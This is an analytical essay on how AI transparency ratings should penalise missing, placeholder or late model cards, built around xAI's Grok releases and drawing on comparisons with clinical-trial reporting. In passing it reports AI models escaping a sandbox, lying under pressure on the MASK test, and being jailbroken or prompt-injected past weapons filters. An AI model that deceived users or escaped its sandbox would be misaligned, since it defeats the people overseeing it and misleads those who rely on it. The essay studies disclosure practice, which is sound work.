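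Readers also learn little about quality from a list of gaps. Reuel and colleagues describe their completeness score as a measure of adequacy, not rigor. Some gaps are too common to distinguish companies. For example, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

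### Whether grading content rewards silence

A company that publishes test results gives critics material to work with. In the launch post for AISafetyClaims.org, Stein-Perlman wrote several paragraphs about flaws in Anthropic's tests and only a few sentences about xAI, which at the time ran no dangerous-capability tests at all. Kahn and Nolan's headline was about Google's "meager" card, and their article mentioned OpenAI's decision to publish none for GPT-4.1 near the end.

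Companies seem to notice that reporting a bad result can make them look worse than reporting nothing. In an interview for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, an employee of a for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." This is only one anonymous comment, and it was about environmental costs, but the same incentive applies to a bad result on weapons or deception.

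The usual reply is that a missing card must always score below a thin one. Under that rule, publishing a thin card can't lower a company's disclosure score, however harshly critics judge the card.

Raters should grade disclosure by how well a company reports its findings, not how favorable they are. Anthropic, for example, should not lose disclosure points for reporting that a model escaped its sandbox. In a broad rating, it may still lose points for the same admission when reviewers judge its safety. Raters can reduce that disadvantage by not giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt there.

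### The placeholder page

If a missing card must always score below a thin one, a company could exploit the rule with very little work. Suppose it releases a model and on the same day posts a page titled "Model Card". The company lists the model's name, release date, inputs and intended uses, and says it tested the model under its safety framework and will publish the results soon. This page would score higher than no page, although users would learn almost nothing from it about the model's safety.

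A placeholder card could score up to 26 points on the AI Transparency Atlas without reporting any safety results. It could earn 10 for basic facts about the model (excluding its architecture and dependencies), 6 for inputs and outputs, and 10 for intended use. Safety evaluation and critical risk are together worth another 45 points. If a mention earned half credit, one vague sentence on each item in those categories would raise the total to 48.5, within the range of smaller providers' scores.

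A card should therefore score above an absent one on safety only if it reports at least one safety result. The rater should still record that the card exists, and can credit its basic facts under a separate indicator. California's SB 53 similarly separates basic facts about a model from summaries of its risk assessments.

A company might respond by adding one easy number, such as how often the model refuses obviously harmful requests. If raters score each risk separately, the company gets credit only for harmful content, because its card still has no results for weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming. Google's April card would likewise get credit for its five scores but not for the dangerous-capability tests it only mentioned.

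Under this approach, a company that has only some of its results ready on release day still earns credit for each risk it covers. The company also does not have to publish dangerous details. It can withhold the questions in a biology test and still report what kind of test it ran, how the model compared with human experts, and what score would have caused concern.

A promise of results "soon" should earn no credit on release day. Within 12 days, Google published the dangerous-capability results it had promised, but a rater can't know in advance which companies will keep their promises.

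## Whether later publication cures the lapse

When a developer releases a model without its card and publishes the card later, a rater has to decide whether the lapse still counts. Later publication cures the lapse if the rater removes all or part of the penalty because of it. The main test case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and published one six weeks later. It has since released at least two more models before publishing their cards.

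### The Grok 4 release

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of Wednesday, July 9, 2025, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Around the same time, an earlier version of the Grok chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", so people were already asking how xAI handled safety. On July 10, Willison (2025) complained that the new model "isn't even accompanied by a model card".

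Researchers at xAI's competitors also criticized the company. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a safety report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" (*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*). Both men had a competing interest, but anyone could check that there was no card.

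xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would come out. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. Hendrycks wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. xAI did respond to complaints about the model's behavior. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI said it had changed the model's standing instructions to stop this.

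xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, 42 days after the release. The line reads "Last updated", but the file name has the same date. It was xAI's first model card, according to Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which called it disappointing. Grok 3, released in February, had therefore gone without one.

### What xAI reported in August

The card covers two versions of the model, one for business customers who use the API and one for the consumer app. These are some of the API results, as proportions:

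| Test | What it measures | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | How often the model answers clearly criminal requests | 0.00 | |
| AgentHarm | How often it goes along with malicious multi-step tasks | 0.14 | |
| MASK | How often it lies under pressure | 0.43 | |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Accuracy in troubleshooting virology experiments | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| BioLP-Bench | Accuracy in finding errors in biology lab protocols | 0.47 | 0.38 |
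| CyBench | Share of hacking challenges solved without guidance | 0.43 | |

xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and said it had put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. On cyberattacks, it relied on outside testers, whom it did not name, to say that Grok 4 was still less capable than a human professional. With its safeguards in place, xAI concluded, the model posed a low risk of malicious use and loss of control.

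The xAI card is substantive and has more on dangerous capabilities than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it has gaps. For example, xAI did not report how often its weapons filters failed. The first such figure came out in November, for a newer filter on Grok 4.1. That filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the request included a prompt injection, an attack that inserts extra instructions.

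### Whether the tests came before the release

xAI gave no dates for its Grok 4 tests and did not state in the card that it had run them before the launch. It described the versions it evaluated as "now available to our customers".

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a coding model, stated that the safety evaluations took place "prior to release" and specified which tests used the final version of the model and which used a slightly earlier one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, also places the tests before release. The Grok 4 card's lack of a statement about timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that xAI tested late. Hendrycks's post suggests that at least some dangerous-capability tests were finished by mid-July.

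Some of the August results may not describe the product that people used in July. xAI wrote that its main safeguard against deception and political bias was the system prompt, which it had changed after the launch. It didn't say when it had added the weapons filters. Scientific American reported that hackers had tricked Grok 4 into explaining how to make bombs, but in the tests reported in the August card, such attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The card doesn't show whether xAI had strengthened its defenses in between or had tested them with weaker attacks than the hackers used.

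### xAI's later cards

| Model | Public release | First card | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | By November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | None, if released that day |
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026 (beta) | April 7, 2026 | 49 days |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None |

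xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's testing as "pre-deployment". The model was already public when xAI wrote the card, so the card would be slightly late if the launch came before November 17.

The release date of Grok 4.20 is the least certain in the table. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet* dates the beta to February 17, while another unofficial list, *All xAI models*, gives March 9, which would make the card 29 days late. Either way, the model came out before the card, since xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes it as already available in the company's web and mobile apps. This card is better than the Grok 4 card on timing, because xAI wrote that it had evaluated safety throughout training and had given outside evaluators an early version.

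xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, by which time it belonged to SpaceX and used the name SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* confirms that customers could use it on July 8. The newsletter *Model Drop* noticed that there was no card at launch, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, criticized the company for releasing no safety benchmarks of any kind. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out six days after the launch, with results on cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks and self-harm. A copy of Park's article from September 10 still has no correction, so a rater who relied on it would record a late card as a missing one.

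SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, and the company's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has the same date. Two models missing from the table also have cards. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* page refers customers to the Grok 4.3 card, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* links to the Grok 4.7 card, but neither page shows whether the card was published on time.

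California's SB 53 was in force when xAI released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, and the company had stated in its safety framework that it complied with the law (xAI, 2025). A card published days or weeks after deployment would miss the law's deadline. Whether xAI broke the law depends on facts that outsiders lack, including how much computation each model took to train and whether xAI posted the required information elsewhere at launch.

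### What a late card repairs

Late publication benefits the public record most. Once the Grok 4 results were public, xAI used them as the baseline in later cards. Readers could then see that Grok 4.1 gave in to users' mistaken suggestions at a rate of about 0.2, up from 0.07 for Grok 4, and that the rate fell to 0.04 or less with Grok 4.20.

The record also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its rules. xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on the same day as the Grok 4 card. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the framework's limit for deployment, a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which Grok 4 met with 43%. Six days later xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1 and released it anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Stein-Perlman argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic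 misalignment, so the breach may not have been dangerous, but outsiders would not have known about it without that model's card.

A record restored by later publication can still contain mistakes. In November xAI disclosed that its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts, although the Grok 4 card had described a test in six languages. Extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.5 card on July 20, it changed the model's score on a search test from 85.3% to 38.4%. This looks like a copying error, because 38.4% matches a score from a different test in the same card and the company went back to 85.3% in August.

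A late card comes too late for people who chose the model at release. A business that built on Grok 4 in July did so without knowing that the model lied in 43% of MASK's test cases. People who adopted it in September could read the card, and existing customers could reconsider. A late card helps more if the model stays current for longer. Grok 4.1 arrived 131 days after Grok 4, so the card's 42-day delay covered about a third of that period.

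A late card is evidence of testing before release only if it dates the tests. Naming the version tested is useful but not enough, because a company can test the final version of a model after releasing it. SpaceXAI says that most of its Grok 4.5 results come from the "final deployed checkpoint", but that doesn't show whether it ran the tests before release.

A card doesn't show that the people in charge used the results, whether it is published on time or late. xAI had published at least five cards of its own by April 2026, when a lawyer asked Musk in court about OpenAI's "safety card" and Musk answered, "Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) interpreted the answer as trolling, so it is weak evidence of what Musk knew.

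### The case for a full cure

A rater that wants the documents published might remove the whole penalty once they are. A company that has already released a model without a card has less reason to finish one if its score can't recover. Most readers of a scorecard also want to know what is public now. For someone choosing a model in October 2025, it mattered more that Grok 4 had a card than that it had lacked one in July.

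xAI also has a legal argument that the later card cured the lapse. The Seoul commitments, the only promise it had made, set no deadline for reporting. If xAI broke that promise at all by releasing Grok 4 without a card, publishing one in August arguably repaired the breach.

The objection to giving full credit for a late card is that it makes the deadline meaningless. Reporters and buyers pay most attention to a model in its first weeks, so a company with bad results would do best to release the model first and publish the card after attention has faded. A competitor that delayed its launch to finish its card would get no extra credit for doing so.

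Snapshot scoring fully cures a lapse, whether or not the rater intended it to. In the AI Safety Index, the 42 days between Grok 4's release and its model card probably fell between two evidence cutoffs. The summer 2025 edition was out by July 17, when Nolan cited it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute stopped taking evidence four to eight weeks before it published its summer edition. A similar interval in 2025 would put the cutoff before Grok 4's release. Even if the cutoff was July 17, the model had been out for only eight days. The next edition came out in December, more than three months after the card.

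The ratings missed the later delays in the same way. Grok 4.20 came out after the winter edition, and its card was public by the next cutoff, on June 3, 2026. The Grok 4.5 delay began in July and lasted six days. xAI's three late cards left users without documentation for up to 97 days in total, probably none of which coincided with a cutoff.

Under snapshot scoring, a company may not get credit for its newest card. The institute judged xAI's testing on the Grok 4.1 card, although the Grok 4.20 card had been public for eight weeks by the June cutoff.

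### The case for no cure

The opposite rule scores a release on launch day and never revises the score. It treats publishing the card at launch as the duty. Even if xAI published a perfect card in August, its July users would still have gone without one. The rule is also hard to game, because a company can't raise its score by publishing a card just before a rater's review. It also matches California's deadline.

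If late cards earn no credit, a company that misses the release date has no reason to publish one afterward. Grok 4.5, whose card was six days late, would score the same as Grok 3, whose card never appeared. The score would also mislead readers. Someone who saw a zero for Grok 4 in 2026 could reasonably conclude that xAI had disclosed nothing about the model's biological capabilities, when the results had been public for months.

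Requests from customers and regulators may give a company that sells to large businesses a reason besides its rating to publish cards. But xAI's history is not encouraging, since it published nothing for Grok 3 in the six months before the Grok 4 card.

### The case for a partial cure

A partial cure gives credit only for what the late card repairs. The company regains credit for the public record, but not for informing users at release. It gets credit for testing before release only if the card shows when the tests took place. For Grok 4, xAI would regain only the credit for the public record.

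This fits the facts best, but one problem is that a company can accept a known, moderate penalty in exchange for a quiet launch. A single partial penalty may not deter it, so there is reason to keep every late card on the company's record after the card comes out. xAI was late with Grok 4, apparently on time with Grok 4.1, late with the next two models in the table and on time with Grok 4.6. Each lapse looks minor once the card is published, and a rater who erased them would miss the pattern.

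Another problem is that companies write their own cards. If the words "prior to release" earned points, companies would add them. A rater should ask for the dates of the main tests, the version tested, and whether the people who approved the launch had the results beforehand, because details like these are easier to disprove.

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page shows why the rater should not let a company set the terms. The company writes there that it publishes detailed model cards "for each of our frontier models". On the evidence since Grok 4, that is close to true, but the sentence contains no date.

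### How clinical-trial researchers count late results

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer. A 2007 US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The usual deadline is one year after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. Sponsors often miss the deadline and post later.

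Researchers studying compliance report two figures. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) examined trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined trials that came due after stricter regulations took effect in 2017.

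| Study | Trials | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |

The two studies selected trials differently, so the table is a poor measure of progress between them. The gap within each row is more useful. In the 2020 study, 964 trials, or 23%, had reported late. If late reporting fully cured the lapse, they would count as successes and the sponsors' compliance rate would be 64%. With no cure, the rate would be 41%, and the late trials would score the same as the 1,523 with no results.

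DeVito and colleagues also run the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that names each trial's sponsor and marks results reported late separately from results that are still overdue. They blamed poor compliance on a lack of enforcement and thought that publicly tracking each sponsor might help in the meantime.

Raters of AI developers can adopt the two counts directly. xAI eventually published cards for all five Grok models in the table above, or 100%. It published two of the five on time, or 40%, assuming Grok 4.1 came out on the date of its card. If xAI never published a card for Grok 3, including that model lowers the rates to 83% and 33%. Raters should also print the list of releases, because with so few of them, one disputed date changes the on-time rate by 17 to 20 percentage points.

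The comparison with clinical trials also fails because AI developers have no registry for safety tests. Sponsors generally have to register a trial around the time it begins, with its planned outcomes and dates, so even when results are published two years late, readers can see when the study took place and what it was meant to measure. Without that record, a late card could describe tests that the company ran after critics complained, or leave out a test that went badly.

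Late results also stay useful for longer in medicine than in AI. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a trial report that comes a year late can still inform most of those prescriptions, while an AI company may replace a model within months. In the United States, the regulator has also normally reviewed a new drug's trial data before the drug goes on sale, even if the public hasn't. No regulator had to approve Grok 4's test results before xAI released it. For those six weeks, the public's only evidence that the tests existed was an adviser's statement.

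## Turning a lapse into a penalty

xAI's 42-day delay with the Grok 4 card could cost the company nothing, about half its credit for that release, or all of it. The result depends on how the rater converts lateness into points. The company's overall grade then depends on how the rater combines its releases.

### Four rules for a single release

Snapshot scoring passes any release whose card is public at the evidence cutoff, while release-day scoring passes a release only if its card was public at launch. A rater can also use a few ordered levels, such as 3 for a card published on time, 2 for one up to 30 days late, 1 for a later card and 0 for no card. The last option is a continuous score that falls with each day of delay.

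The continuous score used here is an illustration, not an existing standard:

credit = content × timeliness

Content runs from 0 for a card with no safety results to 1 for a complete card. Timeliness is 1 − (days late ÷ 90), with a floor of 0.25 for any card that eventually appears. If no card appears, timeliness is 0.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's card came 22 days late, so its timeliness is 1 − 22/90, or 0.76. For Grok 4 the figure is 1 − 42/90, or 0.53. GPT-4.1 gets 0 if OpenAI owed a card, and otherwise the rater leaves it out. Ignoring content for now, and with an evidence cutoff of December 31, 2025, the four rules give these results:

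| Release | At the cutoff | On release day | Ordered levels | Continuous timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pass | Fail | 2 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 | Pass | Fail | 1 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1, if OpenAI owed a card | Fail | Fail | 0 | 0 |

Google and xAI score the same under the cutoff rule as a company that published on time, but under the release-day rule they score the same as one that never published.

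The ordered levels separate all three cases, but only because the boundary is at 30 days. If it were at 45 days, Google and xAI would tie. With any boundary, one extra day can move a company down a whole level.

The continuous score has no such jumps, but timeliness reaches its floor on day 68, so a card three months late scores the same as one three years late. The floor gives a company a reason to publish eventually, but no reason to hurry after day 68.

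### Adding content to the score

The formula multiplies content by timeliness because an average would reward empty pages. A placeholder posted on release day has a timeliness of 1 and a content score of 0, so averaging the two would give it 0.5, while multiplying them gives it 0.

To work through the real cases, a rater needs a number for content. Suppose the rater gives each of five risks (harmful content, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming) 1 point for supported conclusions, half a point for unexplained results and nothing for no results, then divides the total by five. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 0.1, because it had unexplained results on harmful content only. Adding the dangerous-capability results raises the score to 0.5, and adding the June technical report raises it to 0.6. If the rater finds unexplained results on four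 of the five risks in the Grok 4 card, its content score is 0.4 and its credit is 0.4 × 0.53, or 0.21.

Google's credit depends on how the rater treats revisions. If only the first card counts, Google gets 0.1 × 0.76, or 0.08, and finishes behind xAI. But if the first card's date applies to everything Google added later, any company could post one easy result on release day and fill in the rest at leisure. A better method is to score each addition by the date it appeared:

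| Published | Days late | Content added | Timeliness | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | 22 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| April 28 | 34 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.249 |
| June 17 | 84 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Google's total is then about 0.35, ahead of xAI's 0.21. A strict rater might exclude the June results because some of them are for later versions of the model, but that would hardly change the total.

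### Which rankings are stable

The formula also implies a specific trade-off between completeness and speed. A complete card scores higher than an on-time card with a content score of 0.5 if it appears before day 45, the same on day 45, and lower after that. The threshold is day 45 because that is half of 90, not because the date matters for AI safety.

The next table varies the 90 days and keeps the floor at 0.25.

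| Length of the decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro timeliness | Grok 4 timeliness | Day a complete card ties with an on-time card of content 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 60 days | 0.63 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 90 days | 0.76 | 0.53 | 45 |
| 180 days | 0.88 | 0.77 | 90 |

On timeliness alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores at least as high as Grok 4 in every row, and both score at least as high as a missing card, but changing the floor can produce ties. With a 30-day decline, Grok 4 gets the same 0 as GPT-4.1 if the floor is 0, and ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro if the floor is 0.5. A floor of 0.5 also means that a complete card, however late, never scores below an on-time card with half the content.

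When the score includes content, how the rater treats revisions matters more than the length of the decline. For every length in the table, xAI scores higher if only first cards count, and Google scores higher if later additions count too. Raters should therefore decide whether to count later additions before debating whether 90 days is too generous.

### From releases to a company grade

The choice of method can also reverse the order of two companies. One example is a comparison of OpenAI's seven launches from February to November 2025, of which only the GPT-4.1 family lacked a card, with five xAI models from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's other six cards were on time and that xAI released Grok 4.1 on the date of its card.

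| Method | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 card owed | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 card not owed | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average timeliness | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Worst release | 0 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Share of owed cards published at any time | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of owed cards published on time | 86% | 100% | 40% |

If OpenAI owed the GPT-4.1 card, it leads on the average and on the share published on time, while xAI leads on the other two measures. If OpenAI didn't owe the card, it leads or ties on all four. The comparison illustrates the arithmetic and is not a judgment of the companies, because the periods differ and the OpenAI list leaves out deep research, whose card was late.

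Averaging a company's scores takes every release into account, but it can hide a serious lapse. If a company has 20 releases, a missing card for its flagship lowers the average by only 0.05. Grading by the worst release prevents this. However, once a company has received a zero, further lapses can't lower its grade until the next rating period, and a company with many releases has more opportunities for a lapse.

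Drug-trial researchers have faced the same choice. *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices* (Miller, Ross and colleagues, 2019) rated large drug companies as part of the Good Pharma Scorecard project. For the median drug, 95% of trials in patients had public results in some form six months after approval, but only 42% of the drugs had public results for all such trials. The two figures give very different impressions of the same companies.

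The share of owed cards published on time is the easiest measure to explain and check. The average credit across releases is a fairer headline grade because it distinguishes a six-day delay from a six-week one. The rater should list the release with the least credit beside that average.

### Weighting by capability or users

An unweighted average counts a minor variant as much as a flagship. If GPT-4.1 counted double, OpenAI's average would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, and if it counted half, the average would rise to 0.92.

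Weighting by number of users makes sense because a missing card for a popular model leaves more people uninformed. Some evidence also suggests that popularity alone does not lead developers to write better cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no meaningful relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its governance documentation, with popularity explaining less than 1% of the variation. The use of safety terms depended more on which company wrote the card. These were open-weight models, so the pattern may not hold for products such as ChatGPT, but it suggests that a rating weighted by users would add pressure that the market has not provided.

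Weighting penalties by usage is difficult because companies seldom publish usage for each model, and usage on release day is a poor guide to usage three months later. Capability is easier to measure and more closely tied to the severe risks, but which of two models ranks higher can depend on the benchmark. A rater could avoid most of these arguments by giving flagship models a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1, and by publishing in advance how it decides which models are flagships.

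### One lapse counted twice

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, OpenAI would fall from 83% to 67% without its public reports. If those reports were also its only evidence of red-teaming, their absence would lower its score by another ten points, to 57%.

The rater could fix this by leaving out any indicator for which it has no evidence, but that would reward companies for withholding information. OpenAI would then score 17 out of 27, or 63%. A company that earned the same 17 points but admitted to doing no red-teaming would score 17 out of 30, or 57%, so it could gain six percentage points by hiding that fact.

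Reporting a range avoids both problems. The rater scores the unknown indicators first as failures and then as passes, and reports that the company's score lies between 57% and 67%. The company can narrow the range by publishing evidence. If the rating needs a single figure, the rater can use the lower end and state how many of the lost points come from missing documents.

Counting a lapse in two places can be reasonable, since a rater may want to penalize both failures, but it becomes a problem when nobody has decided on the total penalty. In the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, one reviewer might mark a company down for the same missing card under both Risk Assessment and Information Sharing, while another marks it down only once. A note on the grading sheets about where a missing card counts would remove that inconsistency.

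### Whether public ratings change disclosure

A penalty informs readers even if the company doesn't change its behavior, but raters usually hope that it will. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that public assessments can push companies to improve when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. None of the studies below tested the effect of a rating on late model cards, so the evidence comes from a broader AI transparency index and from older fields.

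#### The AI record

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longest record in AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Between the first two editions, which used the same 100 indicators, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company scored in both editions disclosed something new.

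That is a large change in seven months, but for the 2024 edition the index team also began asking companies to write reports on the indicators. Much of the improvement came from those reports. The result shows that many companies will disclose more when someone asks them detailed questions and publishes the answers. It doesn't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the score.

Some of the gains also did not last. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Scores dropped partly because the indicators became stricter, but also because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

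Wan and colleagues also noticed that five large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. They suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a rating is better at discouraging companies from omitting cards than at encouraging them to write excellent ones.

#### Drug companies and universities

In the Good Pharma study, Miller and colleagues scored 12 large drug companies on their policies for sharing trial data, then sent each company the underlying data and gave it 30 days to correct errors or improve its policy. Three companies changed their policies. The number in full compliance rose from three to four, and the median score rose from 63% to 80%.

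The study had no comparison group, and the researchers could not confirm that Gilead, one of the three companies that improved, had acted because of them. The companies also changed written policies, which is easier than changing what they do. Miller and Price (2019), in *Data sharing in clinical trials*, present the result more favorably, writing that almost half of the low-scoring companies improved within 30 days. Three of the nine companies that had fallen short improved, which is only a third, so Miller and Price presumably used a narrower definition of a low score.

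Reporting improved much more at British universities. In January 2019 a parliamentary committee wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies, telling them to post overdue drug-trial results on the EU register by that summer. It planned to call persistent offenders to a public hearing. A public website was already tracking each university's record. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) found that at 20 universities, the average share of due trials with results rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021.

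The 29% average gives a university with one due trial the same weight as one with 61. The trials in the paper's table add up to 119 of 232 with results on the register in 2018 (51%) and 737 of 796 in 2021 (93%). The starting point was therefore better than 29% implies, but the number of trials with results still grew about sixfold.

This study had no control group either, but it allows a comparison between registries. The committee's letter covered only drug trials on the EU register. It did not mention the American registry, where British universities had posted results for only about 10% of their due trials by October 2020. That makes a general trend toward openness an unlikely explanation. The comparison doesn't show how much the tracker contributed, because the letter, a legal duty to report and pressure from campaigners also gave universities reasons to report. *Institutional dashboards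 on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* likewise attributes the high reporting rate on the EU register to a combination of law, tracking, academic campaigns and press coverage.

Private feedback has had much less effect. Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, sent private report cards to 92 investigators responsible for 155 trials at a Berlin hospital. Within a year, six trials had new links to their publications, and one of those also had newly posted results. Most of the investigators who answered a survey liked the report cards, but the researchers concluded that awareness alone is probably not enough. In a randomized trial of reminders that they cite, 24% of the reminded group had posted results after six months, compared with 14% of the others.

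Legal duties may matter more than how a rating penalizes a lapse. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results on the American registry for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% for trials that US mandates covered. The paper suggests that mandates help even if nobody collects fines. However, the two groups of trials differed in other ways. An earlier paper, *The TrialsTracker*, put compliance with the same US law at about one in five.

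#### Ratings of polluters

Research on corporate ratings is more divided. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, reasoned that firms with poor environmental ratings should respond most strongly, especially if they can improve cheaply. A company that has finished its safety tests but not published the results fits that description. Sharkey and Bromley, whose pollution study is described in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, found that firms often emitted less when more of their peers were rated, though this varied with the type of rating and the setting.

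A good rating may lead to worse behavior. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarizes a study of some of the first social-responsibility ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that firms with favorable ratings went on to perform worse.

These studies suggest that rating cards is most likely to work when the rating names a specific document, sets the company a deadline, and reaches someone whose opinion the company cares about. The size of the effect on AI developers is unknown.

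### Side effects and how to reduce them

Companies can respond to a penalty in ways the rater did not want. There is little direct evidence of this for model cards, so most of what follows relies on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons with clinical trials.

A company facing a release-day deadline may publish a rushed, thin card. Something similar may have happened at the British universities, which posted their overdue results by Parliament's short deadline but changed their internal rules much less. In 2020, six of the 20 still had policies that did not reflect the duty to post drug-trial results. Scoring each addition by its own date reduces the problem, because it rewards a company for publishing what is ready and then for adding the rest. A company that publishes half its results on release day and the rest on day 30 earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. If it publishes nothing until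 day 30, it earns 0.67.

If the clock starts at general availability, developers are also likely to lengthen preview periods. Similarly, some drug companies promised to share trial data only after a journal had published the trial, so they could avoid sharing by never publishing. Miller and colleagues closed this loophole by tying their deadline to the drug's approval or the trial's completion. The equivalent for AI models is to start the clock when the public gets access, whatever the developer calls the release.

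If every named release requires a card, a company may also name fewer releases and ship large changes as unannounced updates. Trial trackers have a similar problem. The EU tracker cannot count an unreported trial as overdue unless the register correctly marks it as completed. A rater should therefore keep its own list of releases, using developers' changelogs and outside tests as well as launch posts. It should count a substantial unannounced update as a release from the day it reached users.

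Penalties for broken promises only affect companies that made promises. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, so a company that refused to sign could not get a bad score. Companies can also withdraw their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found safety commitments that had become weaker without clear justification. The best protection against both problems is to hold every company in the rating to the same basic duty to publish, whether or not it promised anything. The rater can list broken and withdrawn promises separately, so that quietly deleting a pledge doesn't look better than failing to meet it.

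Finally, companies may improve only what the rater checks. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 overdue trials without results on the American registry, only four of which were covered by the US reporting law. Companies could respond the same way to a scorecard that examines one flagship model each. Checking a few other releases at random, without telling companies which ones, would make it harder for them to document only the flagship.

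### Expert judgment and fixed formulas

A formula is useful because a company can work out the penalty for a delay before it decides to release the model, and critics can do the same calculation afterward. A well-liked company also gets the same result as an unpopular one. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no indicators partly to reduce subjectivity. They concede that such scores can leave out valuable information, but they published their evidence so that others could score it differently.

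Formulas still require a lot of judgment. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations. That is about as transparent as a rating can be, yet they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Longer checklists have the same problem. AIAL, a research lab whose method for rating AI documents has 242 questions, still has to decide how to combine the answers.

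Precise numbers can also mislead. When Stein-Perlman introduced a redesigned AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader objected to percentages that rested on guesswork and asked what a score of 37% meant. Stein-Perlman was uneasy about the numbers too but thought them much better than nothing. A timeliness score of 0.76 deserves the same caution because it depends on the choice of 90 days as well as the actual 22-day delay.

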